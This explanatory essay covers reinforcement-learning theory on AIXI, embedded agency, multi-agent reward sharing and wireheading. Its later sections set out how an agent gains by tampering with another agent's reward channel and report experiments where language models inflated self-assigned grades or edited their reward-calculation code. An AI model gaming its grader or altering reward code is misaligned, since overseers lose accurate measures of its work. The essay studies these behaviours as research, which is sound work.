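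The commenter cromulented raised a different objection to learning from a twin. B's destruction does not stop A's inputs and is just another input to A, of the same kind as all the others, so A cannot learn from it that inputs might stop. Bensinger makes a similar point in the dialogue, comparing predicting an end to expecting the word "pineapple" after a series of numbers. Xia replies that a good predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then a run of zeros. Bensinger accepts this but doubts that AIXI's complicated history before jumping off a cliff would resemble that series.

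itaibn0 described a case in which it might. A single AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. When one is destroyed, the agent can no longer see or act there. Suppose there are four machines and each brings in a reward of 0.25 per step. As three of them fail, the agent's reward falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0.25, so it has good reason to expect 0 when the last one fails. This evidence is stronger than B's record because it comes from the agent's own reward. But forecasting a reward of 0 is still different from forecasting that no more percepts will arrive.

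### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses can in fact represent an end to its inputs. Wyeth pointed out under Bensinger's essay that some programs run forever without printing anything more, even if none of them has an instruction to halt. For such programs, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the shortfall after a history $x$ the semimeasure loss:

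$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability of a sequence that begins with $x$, and $a$ runs over the symbols that could come next. If $\nu(x)$ is 0.5 and the probabilities of the continuations add up to 0.4, the loss is 0.1. On the usual interpretation, an agent that has reached $x$ then has a 20% chance (0.1/0.5) of dying.

This answers the claim that AIXI cannot conceive of an end, but learning to expect one is still hard. Every percept that arrives lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted silence. After 50 uneventful steps, a hypothesis with a 10% risk of silence at each step keeps only about half a percent of its original weight relative to one with no such risk. The hypothesis that A's inputs stop only when an anvil hits A loses no weight this way, because no anvil has hit A. But B's record doesn't favour it over the hypothesis that A will receive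 zeros forever, since both predict the same garbage on the jack.

The two hypotheses lead to the same decision for an agent whose rewards are never negative, because a missing reward and a reward of 0 both add nothing to the total. According to Wyeth and Hutter, a 2016 paper by Martin, Everitt and Hutter formally identified the loss with a chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. It also found that agents with only negative rewards can be suicidal. The anvil experiment would badly mislead such an agent. If A's rewards ran from −1 to 0, a record that dropped to a steady 0 would show B receiving the best reward available.

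Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the choice with a "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with a reward of 2. The risky action has an even chance of ending the interaction before its reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$, so the safe action, taken every time, is worth 1 in total. The risky action is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

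because the agent has only a $2^{-t}$ chance of still receiving rewards at step $t$.

Wyeth and Hutter also propose interpreting the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may simply have failed as a predictor, and they know of no strong argument that such failures tend to coincide with death. A cautious agent could then assume the worst continuation its rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as death. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest reward is 1, so the agent assumes it will get at least 1 per step even after its hypothesis stops making predictions. The first row below gives their figures, and the other two apply the same rules to related cases.

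| How the agent treats the missing probability | Rewards | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| as death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| as death | −1 and −2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| as ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |

The agent takes the safe action only in the first case. With negative rewards, it prefers the action with the more negative reward because that action may end the series. Whether an agent avoids its own end therefore depends on where zero lies on its reward scale and on what it assumes about the absence of rewards. Neither can be determined from B's record.

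### An agent outside its own hypotheses

None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself, so A cannot have an exact hypothesis about B either. AIXItl has the same limit because it considers only programs that are small and fast compared with itself. A commenter, V_V, expected AIXI to use a weighted mixture of computable approximations to the agent instead. That may be enough for the anvil, since predicting the signal from a crushed reward wire does not require predicting B's decisions, but it is a poorer basis for predicting how a working twin will act.

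One remedy is to let the agent predict its own actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied "joint AIXI", which applies universal prediction to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. After a history $h$ and a choice of action $a$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ is proportional to

$$w_i\, \nu_i(h a)$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight and $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it gives to everything so far, including the agent's own actions. In ordinary AIXI, only the percepts count.

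Suppose B always faces a situation one step before A does. Under one hypothesis, the same program drives both machines, and A has a 90% chance of repeating B's action. Under a rival hypothesis, the chance is 50%. After ten repetitions, joint AIXI's odds in favour of the first hypothesis have risen by a factor of $1.8^{10}$, or about 357. Ordinary AIXI can't learn this because none of its hypotheses predicts A's actions. Joint AIXI can therefore learn the sort of law that matheist had in mind, which covers decisions as well as wires.

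However, joint AIXI's actions still come from a process that its hypotheses do not contain, so the usual learning guarantees fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for a very simple environment, in which the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards 0, even though the rule never changes. The probability that AIXI assigns to the same rewards never falls below a fixed positive number.

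Rescaling joint AIXI's predictions at every step so that they add up to 1 partly fixes the failure. The rescaled probability of the correct next percept then approaches 1 in any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts. It is an open question whether anything similar holds in environments with chance events. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence of actions itself.

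### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles remove the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a machine is to output 1, even if that machine consults the oracle. For example, a machine could query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers at random, the machine outputs each digit half the time and neither answer is false.

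Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used this device in 2015 to build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include machines as powerful as itself. A can then have an exact hypothesis about B. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate such an oracle better over time. Its serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

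Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combined the oracle with joint prediction. His "self-reflective AIXI" predicts its future actions instead of assuming it will control them. At each step it picks the action after which it expects the most reward, given its predictions of its later actions.

This matters when something interferes with the machine itself. In an example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning properly and −2 for misbehaving, and it misbehaves 40% of the time in a contaminated room. AIXI expects a reward of 1, while a robot that predicts its own errors expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 and stays outside. If the second robot could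 also read the record of an identical robot that had gone in first, it might learn about these errors without entering.

An agent that predicts its own actions can miss a good option because it doubts that it will follow through. In an example suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but it is unsure whether it will swim or let itself sink once it is in the water. If reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0, the agent jumps only if it puts its chance of swimming above 50%. An agent that starts with a lower estimate never jumps, so it never learns that it would have swum. AIXI would jump at once because it assumes it will carry out its plan.

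Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. He expected an agent's learning from its own actions to affect games against copies with the same source code, but had not yet studied such games. So nobody has shown what two such agents would do in matheist's room. Having an exact model of B would not change A's goal, because B's reward would still be something A observes, not part of the sum A maximises.

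### After a copy

The boundary between A's reward and B's is clear because they were always two machines, but it is less clear if A can copy itself. Vanessa Kosoy has studied populations of robots in which each robot is an ordinary reinforcement learner, but the environment can copy it along with its memory. A commenter on her model gave the simple example of a robot that gambles until it wins and then copies itself.

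Suppose that 1,000 robots each play a lottery once with a 1% chance of winning, and that each winner makes 99 copies of itself. Ten robots win and 990 lose. After the copying, 1,000 of the 1,990 robots remember winning, so a robot picked at random has about an even chance of remembering a win, although the chance of winning the lottery is still 1%. In Kosoy's model, a policy's value is the expected total reward in the history of a robot picked at random from a late population. Copying the winners therefore raises the policy's value a great deal, even though no robot has tampered with the lottery or its own reward channel.

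Kosoy also showed that such a population does not fit the kind of hypothesis AIXI uses. In her example, one action puts a robot in either of two states with equal probability, so of 100 robots, about 50 end up in each. If every robot then takes an action that duplicates those in the first state, about 100 of the resulting 150 robots, or two thirds, remember landing in that state. If the action duplicates those in the second state instead, only a third remember landing in the first. The probability that a robot should give to the first outcome thus depends on what the robots do afterwards, whereas AIXI's hypotheses derive each percept's probability from the past alone. Kosoy argued that agents based on infra-Bayesianism could learn in such settings. She developed this framework with Alex Appel for environments that may lie outside an agent's hypotheses or may simulate what the agent will do,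 and discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021).

AIXI's formula has one reward $r_t$ per step, so it does not specify what to maximize when two machines each receive one. Suppose a cleaning robot receives 0.6 per step, but would receive 0.4 if it copied itself and shared the work, as would its copy. Copying raises the robot's reward to 0.8 if "my reward" means the sum over both machines, but lowers it to 0.4 if it means the average or the reward of the original body. The designer has to choose between these definitions before the robot can decide whether to copy itself.

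Once the copy exists, the two robots share a past but have separate reward channels. If each runs AIXI's rule on its own percepts, each maximises its own reward (the 0.4) and treats the other's reward, which it can read through a jack, only as an observation.

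## Learners that observe other agents' rewards

An AIXI agent that reads its twin's reward through a jack still maximises only its own reward. Ordinary learning agents can use another agent's reward as evidence about their own reward function, or their designers can make it part of what they maximise. The evidence helps only if the two reward functions are similar. Making the other agent's reward part of the objective gives the learner a reason to care about it even if the functions differ, but also a reason to interfere with the other agent's reward channel.

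### What another agent's reward is evidence of

The simplest case is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option pays a random reward with a fixed average. Suppose that cleaning robots A and B can each use any of several cleaning fluids, for rewards between 0 and 1. A has never tried the green fluid, but it has read B's reward on each of the 50 occasions when B used it. If the two robots share a reward function, those readings are as useful to A as its own would be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of random numbers strays from the true mean, gives a 95% margin of

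$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \cdot 50}} \approx 0.19$$

If B averaged 0.7, A can expect an average between about 0.51 and 0.89. If A knows nothing about how the two reward functions are related, it can't learn anything about its own payoff from B's readings, whether it has 50 or 5,000 of them.

Agents' rewards can also be similar without being identical. *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation* (2020) studies agents whose rewards for the same option can differ. It describes earlier work that assumed clusters of agents with a common reward distribution, or a graph indicating which agents may be similar. Suppose A knows that its average for the green fluid is within 0.1 of B's. B's 50 readings then give A a margin of 0.29, the same as A would get by using the fluid 22 times itself. The margin from B's readings never falls below 0.1, however often B uses the fluid.

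These margins allow for chance but not for a faulty channel. If B's receiver always outputs 1, A will become confident that the green fluid is excellent, and only its own trials can correct the mistake.

### Sharing experience in one environment

In most tasks, an agent also has to learn which states its actions lead to. Tuynman and Ortner (2022), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents*, considered $n$ agents that act in the same Markov decision process with possibly different reward functions. Every agent sees the states, actions and rewards of all the others, but its actions don't affect their states or rewards.

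Each agent uses a version of an algorithm called UCRL2. It keeps a margin of error around everything it has estimated, then acts as if the most favourable world within those margins were the real one. In slightly changed notation, the margins for action $a$ in state $s$ are

$$\text{reward: } \sqrt{\frac{7 \log(2SKnt/\delta)}{2\,N_{\text{own}}(s,a)}} \qquad \text{transitions: } \sqrt{\frac{14\,S \log(2Kt/\delta)}{N_{\text{all}}(s,a)}}$$

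Here $S$ and $K$ are the numbers of states and actions, $t$ is the time step and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error. The margin for rewards depends on $N_{\text{own}}$, the number of times the agent itself has taken the action in that state, while the margin for transitions depends on $N_{\text{all}}$, the total for all the agents. If ten robots have each turned left at the lift 100 times, each robot can use all 1,000 visits to learn where the turn leads, but only its own 100 to learn its reward. The shared visits make the transition margin about 3.2 times narrower than the robot's own visits would.

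Tuynman and Ortner proved that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the total regret of all the agents after $T$ steps is at most

$$15\left(D\sqrt{S} + \sqrt{n}\right)\sqrt{SKnT \log(8KnT/\delta)}$$

where $D$ is again the greatest expected travel time between two states. Dividing by $n$ gives the average per agent:

$$15\left(\frac{D\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{n}} + 1\right)\sqrt{SKT \log(8KnT/\delta)}$$

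The fraction in the bracket comes from learning how the world works and shrinks as more agents share their experience, while the 1 comes from each agent learning its own rewards and stays the same. With 25 states and $D = 10$, the bracket is 51 for a single agent, 11 for 25 agents and 2 for 2,500.

If all the agents have the same reward function, they can also pool their reward data. The average bound then becomes $34DS\sqrt{KT\log(8KnT/\delta)/n}$, which keeps falling roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Tuynman and Ortner remark that other agents' rewards are useful only in this case.

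The remark holds only if the agents don't affect each other. If two robots shared a narrow corridor, A could use B's rewards to predict where B would go next, even if A's own reward function were quite different. The theorems also give upper bounds only on the group's regret, so they don't guarantee that any particular agent will benefit. For example, if B spends all its time upstairs, its data are of little use to a robot that works downstairs.

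### Objectives that include others' rewards

Designers sometimes want A to act on B's reward even though it reveals nothing about A's own. A common reason is a social dilemma, where everyone ends up worse off if each agent pursues only its own reward. In the game Clean Up, for example, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, and apples stop growing when waste fills a river. Cleaning the river earns no reward, so self-interested learners rarely do it.

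The usual remedy is to give agent $i$ the reward

$$u_i = r_i + F_i(x_1, \dots, x_N)$$

where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward, $x_j$ measures how well agent $j$ has been doing, and $F_i$ is a "social preference". A single reward says little about who is ahead, so $x_j$ is typically a running sum in which older rewards count for less. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compare three preferences from earlier work:

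- A benevolent agent adds the others' average outcome, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$.
- An agent with a social value orientation adds a mixture of its own outcome and the others' average, in a ratio set by an angle.
- An inequity-averse agent subtracts a penalty with weight $\alpha$ for being behind others and one with weight $\beta$ for being ahead.

Suppose A earns 0.6 per step and B earns 0.4, and ignore the running sums. If A is benevolent with $\alpha = 0.5$, its total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If A is inequity-averse with $\beta = 0.5$, its total is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If A could share the work so that both robots earned 0.55, these totals would rise to 0.825 and 0.55, so either preference would lead A to share.

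Both calculations require A to know B's reward. A simulation can easily provide it, but people can't observe how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and car manufacturers have no reason to share their cars' objectives with other manufacturers' cars.

### Estimating a reward that the agent cannot see

Mohamed and colleagues replace the missing reward with an estimate based on the agent's own experience. During training, each agent sees every agent's observations and actions but only its own rewards. From its own record, agent $i$ learns a function $f_i$ that predicts its reward from an observation, an action and the next observation. It then applies the same function to agent $j$'s record:

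$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j)$$

This is the reward that $i$ would have expected in $j$'s place. Each agent's observations are centred on itself, so an apple about to be eaten looks much the same in any agent's record. If the two agents share a reward function, $\hat r_{ij}$ estimates $j$'s actual reward, as long as the record shows the rewarded event and $i$ has experienced something similar. An agent that only cleans may stop encountering apples and forget what they are worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded moments and trains on them repeatedly.

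Agent $i$ can learn from the estimates in two ways. One method adds the social preference to $i$'s reward, and works best with a look-ahead that also counts $i$'s estimate of the value of $j$'s next state. The other leaves the reward unchanged and changes the number that multiplies the gradient in the policy update, so that $i$'s action gets more credit when the others do better than expected.

Mohamed and colleagues tested agents in three games:

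- **Escape Room.** Five agents each choose to stay, pull a lever or go to a door. Pulling costs 1. If at least three agents pull in the same step, everyone at the door gets 10, so the best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.
- **Clean Up.** Five agents play for 1,000 steps.
- **Commons Harvest.** Seven agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. An agent can also fire a beam, which costs it 1 and costs any agent it hits 50.

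The baselines were learners without a social preference and learners that saw the true rewards. The table gives the group's total return per episode at the end of training, averaged over eight runs, with the poorest agent's return in brackets.

| Learner | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No social preference | −0.3 | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
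| Benevolent, estimates in the policy update | 15.7 | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimates in the reward, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

Agents can therefore learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In Clean Up, they also shared the proceeds more evenly than benevolent agents that saw each other's true rewards. Those benevolent agents split into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

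The learners in the table also differ in where the social preference enters, so the table does not show that estimates are as good as true rewards. Benevolent agents that add the estimates to their reward without a look-ahead allow a closer comparison, because the true-reward agents add true rewards in the same way. These benevolent agents almost matched the true-reward agents in Clean Up, scoring 1,512 against 1,530. In Escape Room they scored 0, because agents that never reach the open door never learn that it gives a reward. In Commons Harvest they averaged −1,604, with enormous variation between runs.

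The look-ahead may also explain why inequity-averse agents did better in Clean Up with estimated rewards than with true ones. An agent that has just eaten seems much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. Counting those future apples removes most of the apparent gap, and it doubled the group's harvest. In this comparison, the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead.

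The look-ahead did harm when agents could see only the 15 × 15 squares around them. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents with this limited view harvested nothing, whether they used estimated or true rewards, even though the estimates remained accurate.

Better knowledge of rewards did not solve every cooperation problem either. In Escape Room, the same three agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, which reduced the reward of an agent that had been ahead. The agents then shared the lever-pulling, but the total reward for five benevolent agents fell to about 13.5 because the wrong number of them often pulled. Replacing the private ledgers with a shared one that held the true returns left the total at about 13.5, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

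### When the rewards differ

If the agents have different reward functions, $\hat r_{ij}$ estimates the reward that $i$ would get in $j$'s position, not the reward that $j$ gets. Mohamed and colleagues tested this by making an apple worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five Clean Up agents. Those two then valued every apple at 2, whoever ate it, and the other three valued every apple at 1.

The agents with estimates still shared more evenly than those with true rewards. Under benevolence, the poorest agent received 101 with estimates and 1 with true rewards. Under inequity aversion, it received 224 and 117. But none of the learners took into account differences in how much agents valued apples, even those that could see them. The agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others and ended up with about twice the return. The experiment therefore can't show whether judging others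 by one's own rewards misleads an agent that would otherwise act on those differences.

The problem is harder when agents get their rewards from different events. Suppose agent A gets its reward for dry floors and agent B for watering plants. A's model may score B's record lowest when B is doing its job best. If A is benevolent, it would then raise its estimate of B's welfare by hiding the watering can.

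Learning from B's rewards and estimating those rewards both depend on the assumption that A and B have the same reward function. If A can see B's rewards, it can test this assumption by trying the same actions itself, but otherwise it has no direct way to discover that its estimates are wrong.

### Helping without any reward estimate

Earlier researchers avoided the assumption by having agents help without estimating a reward. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained a helper to maximise the choices open to another agent, the leader. One measure of choice is the number of states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. The method relies on the idea that having more options is useful for most goals.

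In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another grid world, the apple lay in a dead end. A helper that counted only the leader's next few moves blocked the entrance, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go.

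In larger environments, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the entropy of the leader's next action, which is highest when the leader is equally likely to take any action. In a game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, a helper trained on this measure did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. The first helper didn't need that reward, but the researchers calculated the entropy directly from the leader's policy, which an outside observer would have to estimate.

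The simpler measure can also favour indecision. A leader that picks among four moves with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. One that heads for its goal with probability 0.97, and takes each of the other moves with probability 0.01, has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. The helper therefore scores more when the leader moves at random, unless getting the leader to its goal opens up more choices later.

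Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for affecting what others do. Agent $k$ receives a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and an influence reward:

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

For each other agent $j$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the probabilities of $j$'s actions, given what $k$ actually did, are from their average over everything $k$ might have done. Suppose B goes left with probability 0.9 if A goes left and 0.1 if A goes right, and A is equally likely to do either. When A goes left, it earns an influence reward of 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. If B ignored A, the reward would be 0.

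In Clean Up, one agent trained this way moved only when pursuing an apple, so its movements signaled to the others that there were apples they couldn't see. Jaques and colleagues first calculated influence from the other agents' policies. In a later experiment, each agent instead learned to predict the others from their observed actions. Groups of these agents collected more reward than the best earlier agents, which could see each other's rewards.

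Jaques and colleagues acknowledged, however, that influence need not be helpful. A robot that blocks a corridor, for example, also changes what other robots do. The researchers argued that influence through messages is safer because a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. Agents that were influenced more often by messages tended to receive more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in a harvesting game. These agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would have lost its influence.

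### Another agent's reward channel as a target

Some agents can change each other's rewards by design. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), each agent can give rewards to the others, who add them to what they get from the environment. After the recipient has learned from a reward, the giver adjusts the rewards it gives to increase its own reward from the environment, minus a penalty for what it gives away. In an Escape Room with two agents, receiving a reward of 2 makes pulling the lever worth 1 to the recipient. Even after deducting the full 2, the giver keeps 8 of the 10 it gets at the door. In the experiments, such agents consistently reached the best possible result in Escape Room.

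In that system, the agent that gives rewards changes B's reward only to influence B's behavior. If A's objective includes B's observed reward, A also benefits directly from raising that reward, even if B's behavior stays the same. A then has an incentive to tamper with B's reward function, like the incentive Everitt and colleagues described for an agent to tamper with its own.

The following calculation does not come from any of these papers. Suppose A maximises its own reward plus 0.5 times B's observed reward, and B averages 0.4 per step. If A fixes B's channel so that it always outputs 1, A gains

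$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$$

per step. If A normally earns 0.6 per step and has to stop work for five steps to reach B's receiver, it loses 3 and makes up the loss in ten steps. Securing A's own channel doesn't remove this incentive.

B now gets the same reward whatever it does, so further training no longer teaches it to clean well. A reward-maximising B would have no reason to resist this change. If B's true reward falls from 0.4 to 0, the sum the designers intended drops by 0.2 per step, while the sum A observes rises by 0.3.

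If A is instead inequity-averse, disliking being either ahead or behind, and it earns 0.6, it does best to set B's reading to exactly 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, A gains only 0.1 per step by doing this.

Self-referenced estimates remove the direct incentive to tamper with B's channel, because A never reads it. But A's estimate depends on B's observations, so A could gain the same 0.3 by putting something in front of B's camera that A's model scores as 1. A could also tamper with its own channel. If that channel always outputs 1 and A keeps training its reward model on the output, the model will learn to score everything as 1, including whatever happens to B. A would then gain 0.4 from its own reward and 0.3 from its estimate of B's.

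## Language models that grade their own work

A language model that grades its own answers can tamper with its reward directly if its trainers use the grade as that reward, whereas a cleaning robot usually has to reach its reward channel first. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and Hans Ting worked out when such a model gains by inflating its grades, then trained two small models to see whether they would. Several training methods already rely on a model's judgement of its own outputs, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers to produce training data.

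### When a top grade beats honest work

Africa and Ting start from a partially observed decision process. After an action $a$ leads to a hidden state $s'$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(o \mid s', a)$, and its observed reward depends only on $o$. An action is "task-focused" if it affects the observation only by changing the state:

$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s')$$

Any other action can raise the observed reward directly. Which actions count as doing so depends on how the designer defines them, as with tampering in general, but a self-assigned grade is a clear case because it changes only the observed reward.

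Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the paper's lemma has three conditions:

- One action, $a_w$, gives an expected observed reward of 1 in every state.
- No task-focused action gives an expected observed reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The agent can always take $a_w$.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For every task-focused action $a$ and every discount factor below 1,

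$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \;\ge\; 1 - r_{\text{task}} \;>\; 0$$

If an agent that maximises observed reward can always give itself the top score, and honest work always earns less on average, then the agent does best by giving itself the top score at every step, however far ahead it looks. An agent that always takes $a_w$ earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can earn. An agent that works honestly for one step earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on that step and can't make up the difference later.

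For a language model, each action is a pair $(y, g)$ of an answer and a grade, and the observed reward is $g$. Suppose the model answers 60% of questions correctly, its honest grade for every answer is 0.6, and its discount factor is 0.9. Its return is 10 if it always writes a grade of 1, 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 if it grades honestly once and writes 1 from then on, and 6 if it always grades honestly. The first two returns differ by 0.4, which is $1 - r_{\text{task}}$.

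A model that knows which of its answers are right doesn't quite fit the lemma. Its honest grades are 1 on six questions in ten and 0 on the other four, which still average 0.6. Inflating its grades increases its reward only on the four wrong answers, because an honest grade already earns the top reward on the other six.

The lemma also doesn't imply that answers will get worse, because a correct answer and nonsense earn the same reward if both get a grade of 1.

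### Three training conditions

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, models with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarise news articles in one sentence. ROUGE, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, provided the true score for the last task. There were three training conditions:

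| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What is the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the external score |
| Honest | yes | the external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples of a task. In each round the model wrote an answer and, in the second and third conditions, a grade. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, then compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards. If the reward was above the average, the update made the answer and the grade more likely, and if it was below, less likely.

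The paper measures grade inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. In the Selfgrade condition, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Llama's observed reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks under self-grading, but Mistral still solved 75% of the arithmetic problems while inflating its grades.

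In the Honest condition, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. The models overrated their summaries even when doing so did not increase their reward.

### What the comparison isolates

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same prompts and wrote grades in the same way, so the extra inflation under Selfgrade, about 0.37 for summaries, comes from making the grade the reward. Comparing Selfgrade with Control alone could not separate this effect from ordinary overconfidence, because the Control models never graded themselves.

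However, this change both gave the model control of its reward and removed the external score from training. A model given random rewards would also have had no feedback on its summaries. The low true scores under Selfgrade may therefore reflect the missing feedback. They account for part of the 0.37, since inflation increases when the true score falls.

The differences between tasks are also hard to interpret. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where honest work has a lower expected reward. But a grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus the true score. Mistral scored 75% on arithmetic, so its inflation there could be at most 0.25, while inflation on a summary that scores 0.20 could reach 0.80. ROUGE also gives low scores to good summaries that use different words from the reference, so a grade of 0.7 might be fair and still count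 as inflation.

The experiment also does not show that the models knew how their grades became rewards. Suppose a model writes a grade of 0.6 half the time and 1 the other half, so the running average is 0.8. Each update makes grades above the average more likely and grades below it less likely, so repeated updates produce a model that always writes 1. The reward changes the model's parameters, but the model never needs to observe or predict the reward. Once every grade is 1, the running average approaches 1 too, and the updates stop giving the model any information about its answers.

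The same rule may explain Mistral's arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the inflated grade as additive sources of reward. In the Selfgrade condition, however, the grade is the only reward. More simply, Mistral may at first have given higher grades to correct answers. Training would then have reinforced correct answers along with high grades, until the grades became too uniform to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

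Researchers could test whether a model represents the reward channel by telling it that low grades now earn the reward and seeing whether it changes its grades before any further training. They would still have to rule out that it was just following the hint. OpenAI describes a similar ambiguity on its alignment blog. A model wrote more list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, after training taught it that a grader rewarded them. It might have been seeking reward, but it might also have inferred that the user wanted them, or the training might just have primed it to use them.

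In the Honest condition, the self-grade had no effect on the reward and much of the inflation disappeared. Africa and Ting warn that separating the grade from the reward may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. People might use its grades to decide whether to deploy it or to select future training data, which would give it another reason to inflate them.

### Models that edited their reward code

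An earlier experiment required models to do more than write a high number. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game, starting with easy ones. The first rewarded political sycophancy, and later ones rewarded making a checklist look complete when the work was unfinished. In the final task, used only for testing, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward.

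Some models did so without any training on that task, at a rate below 1% according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). Neither retraining the models to avoid gaming nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The models had to take several deliberate actions to find and change the reward code, so this behaviour is closer than self-grading to the tampering in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. The experiment doesn't establish why the models did it, because the earlier tasks had already rewarded them for altering records of their work.

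In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the series of tasks and trained OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on it. They used expert iteration, in which trainers sample many attempts, keep those with a high reward and train the model to imitate them. In the standard version, where the model got one attempt at a time, it never edited its reward code. The researchers stopped two of the three runs early because the gaming had not spread far enough to supply more training examples.

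In a second version, the model saw its reward after each attempt, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again, up to five times. The researchers allowed both versions the same amount of generated text. In two of three runs, the model trained with retries edited its reward code in rare cases, even though it got only one attempt in the test.

Reflection also helped models find ways to game the tasks without any training. On one of the checklist tasks, gpt-4o-mini never gamed its reward in 10,000 separate attempts, but did so in 2% of the sessions in which it could reflect and retry. Other models reached rates of up to 97%. The models' parameters did not change, and the reward affected their behaviour because they could read it. Without training, reflection never led the two models tested on the final task to edit the reward code.

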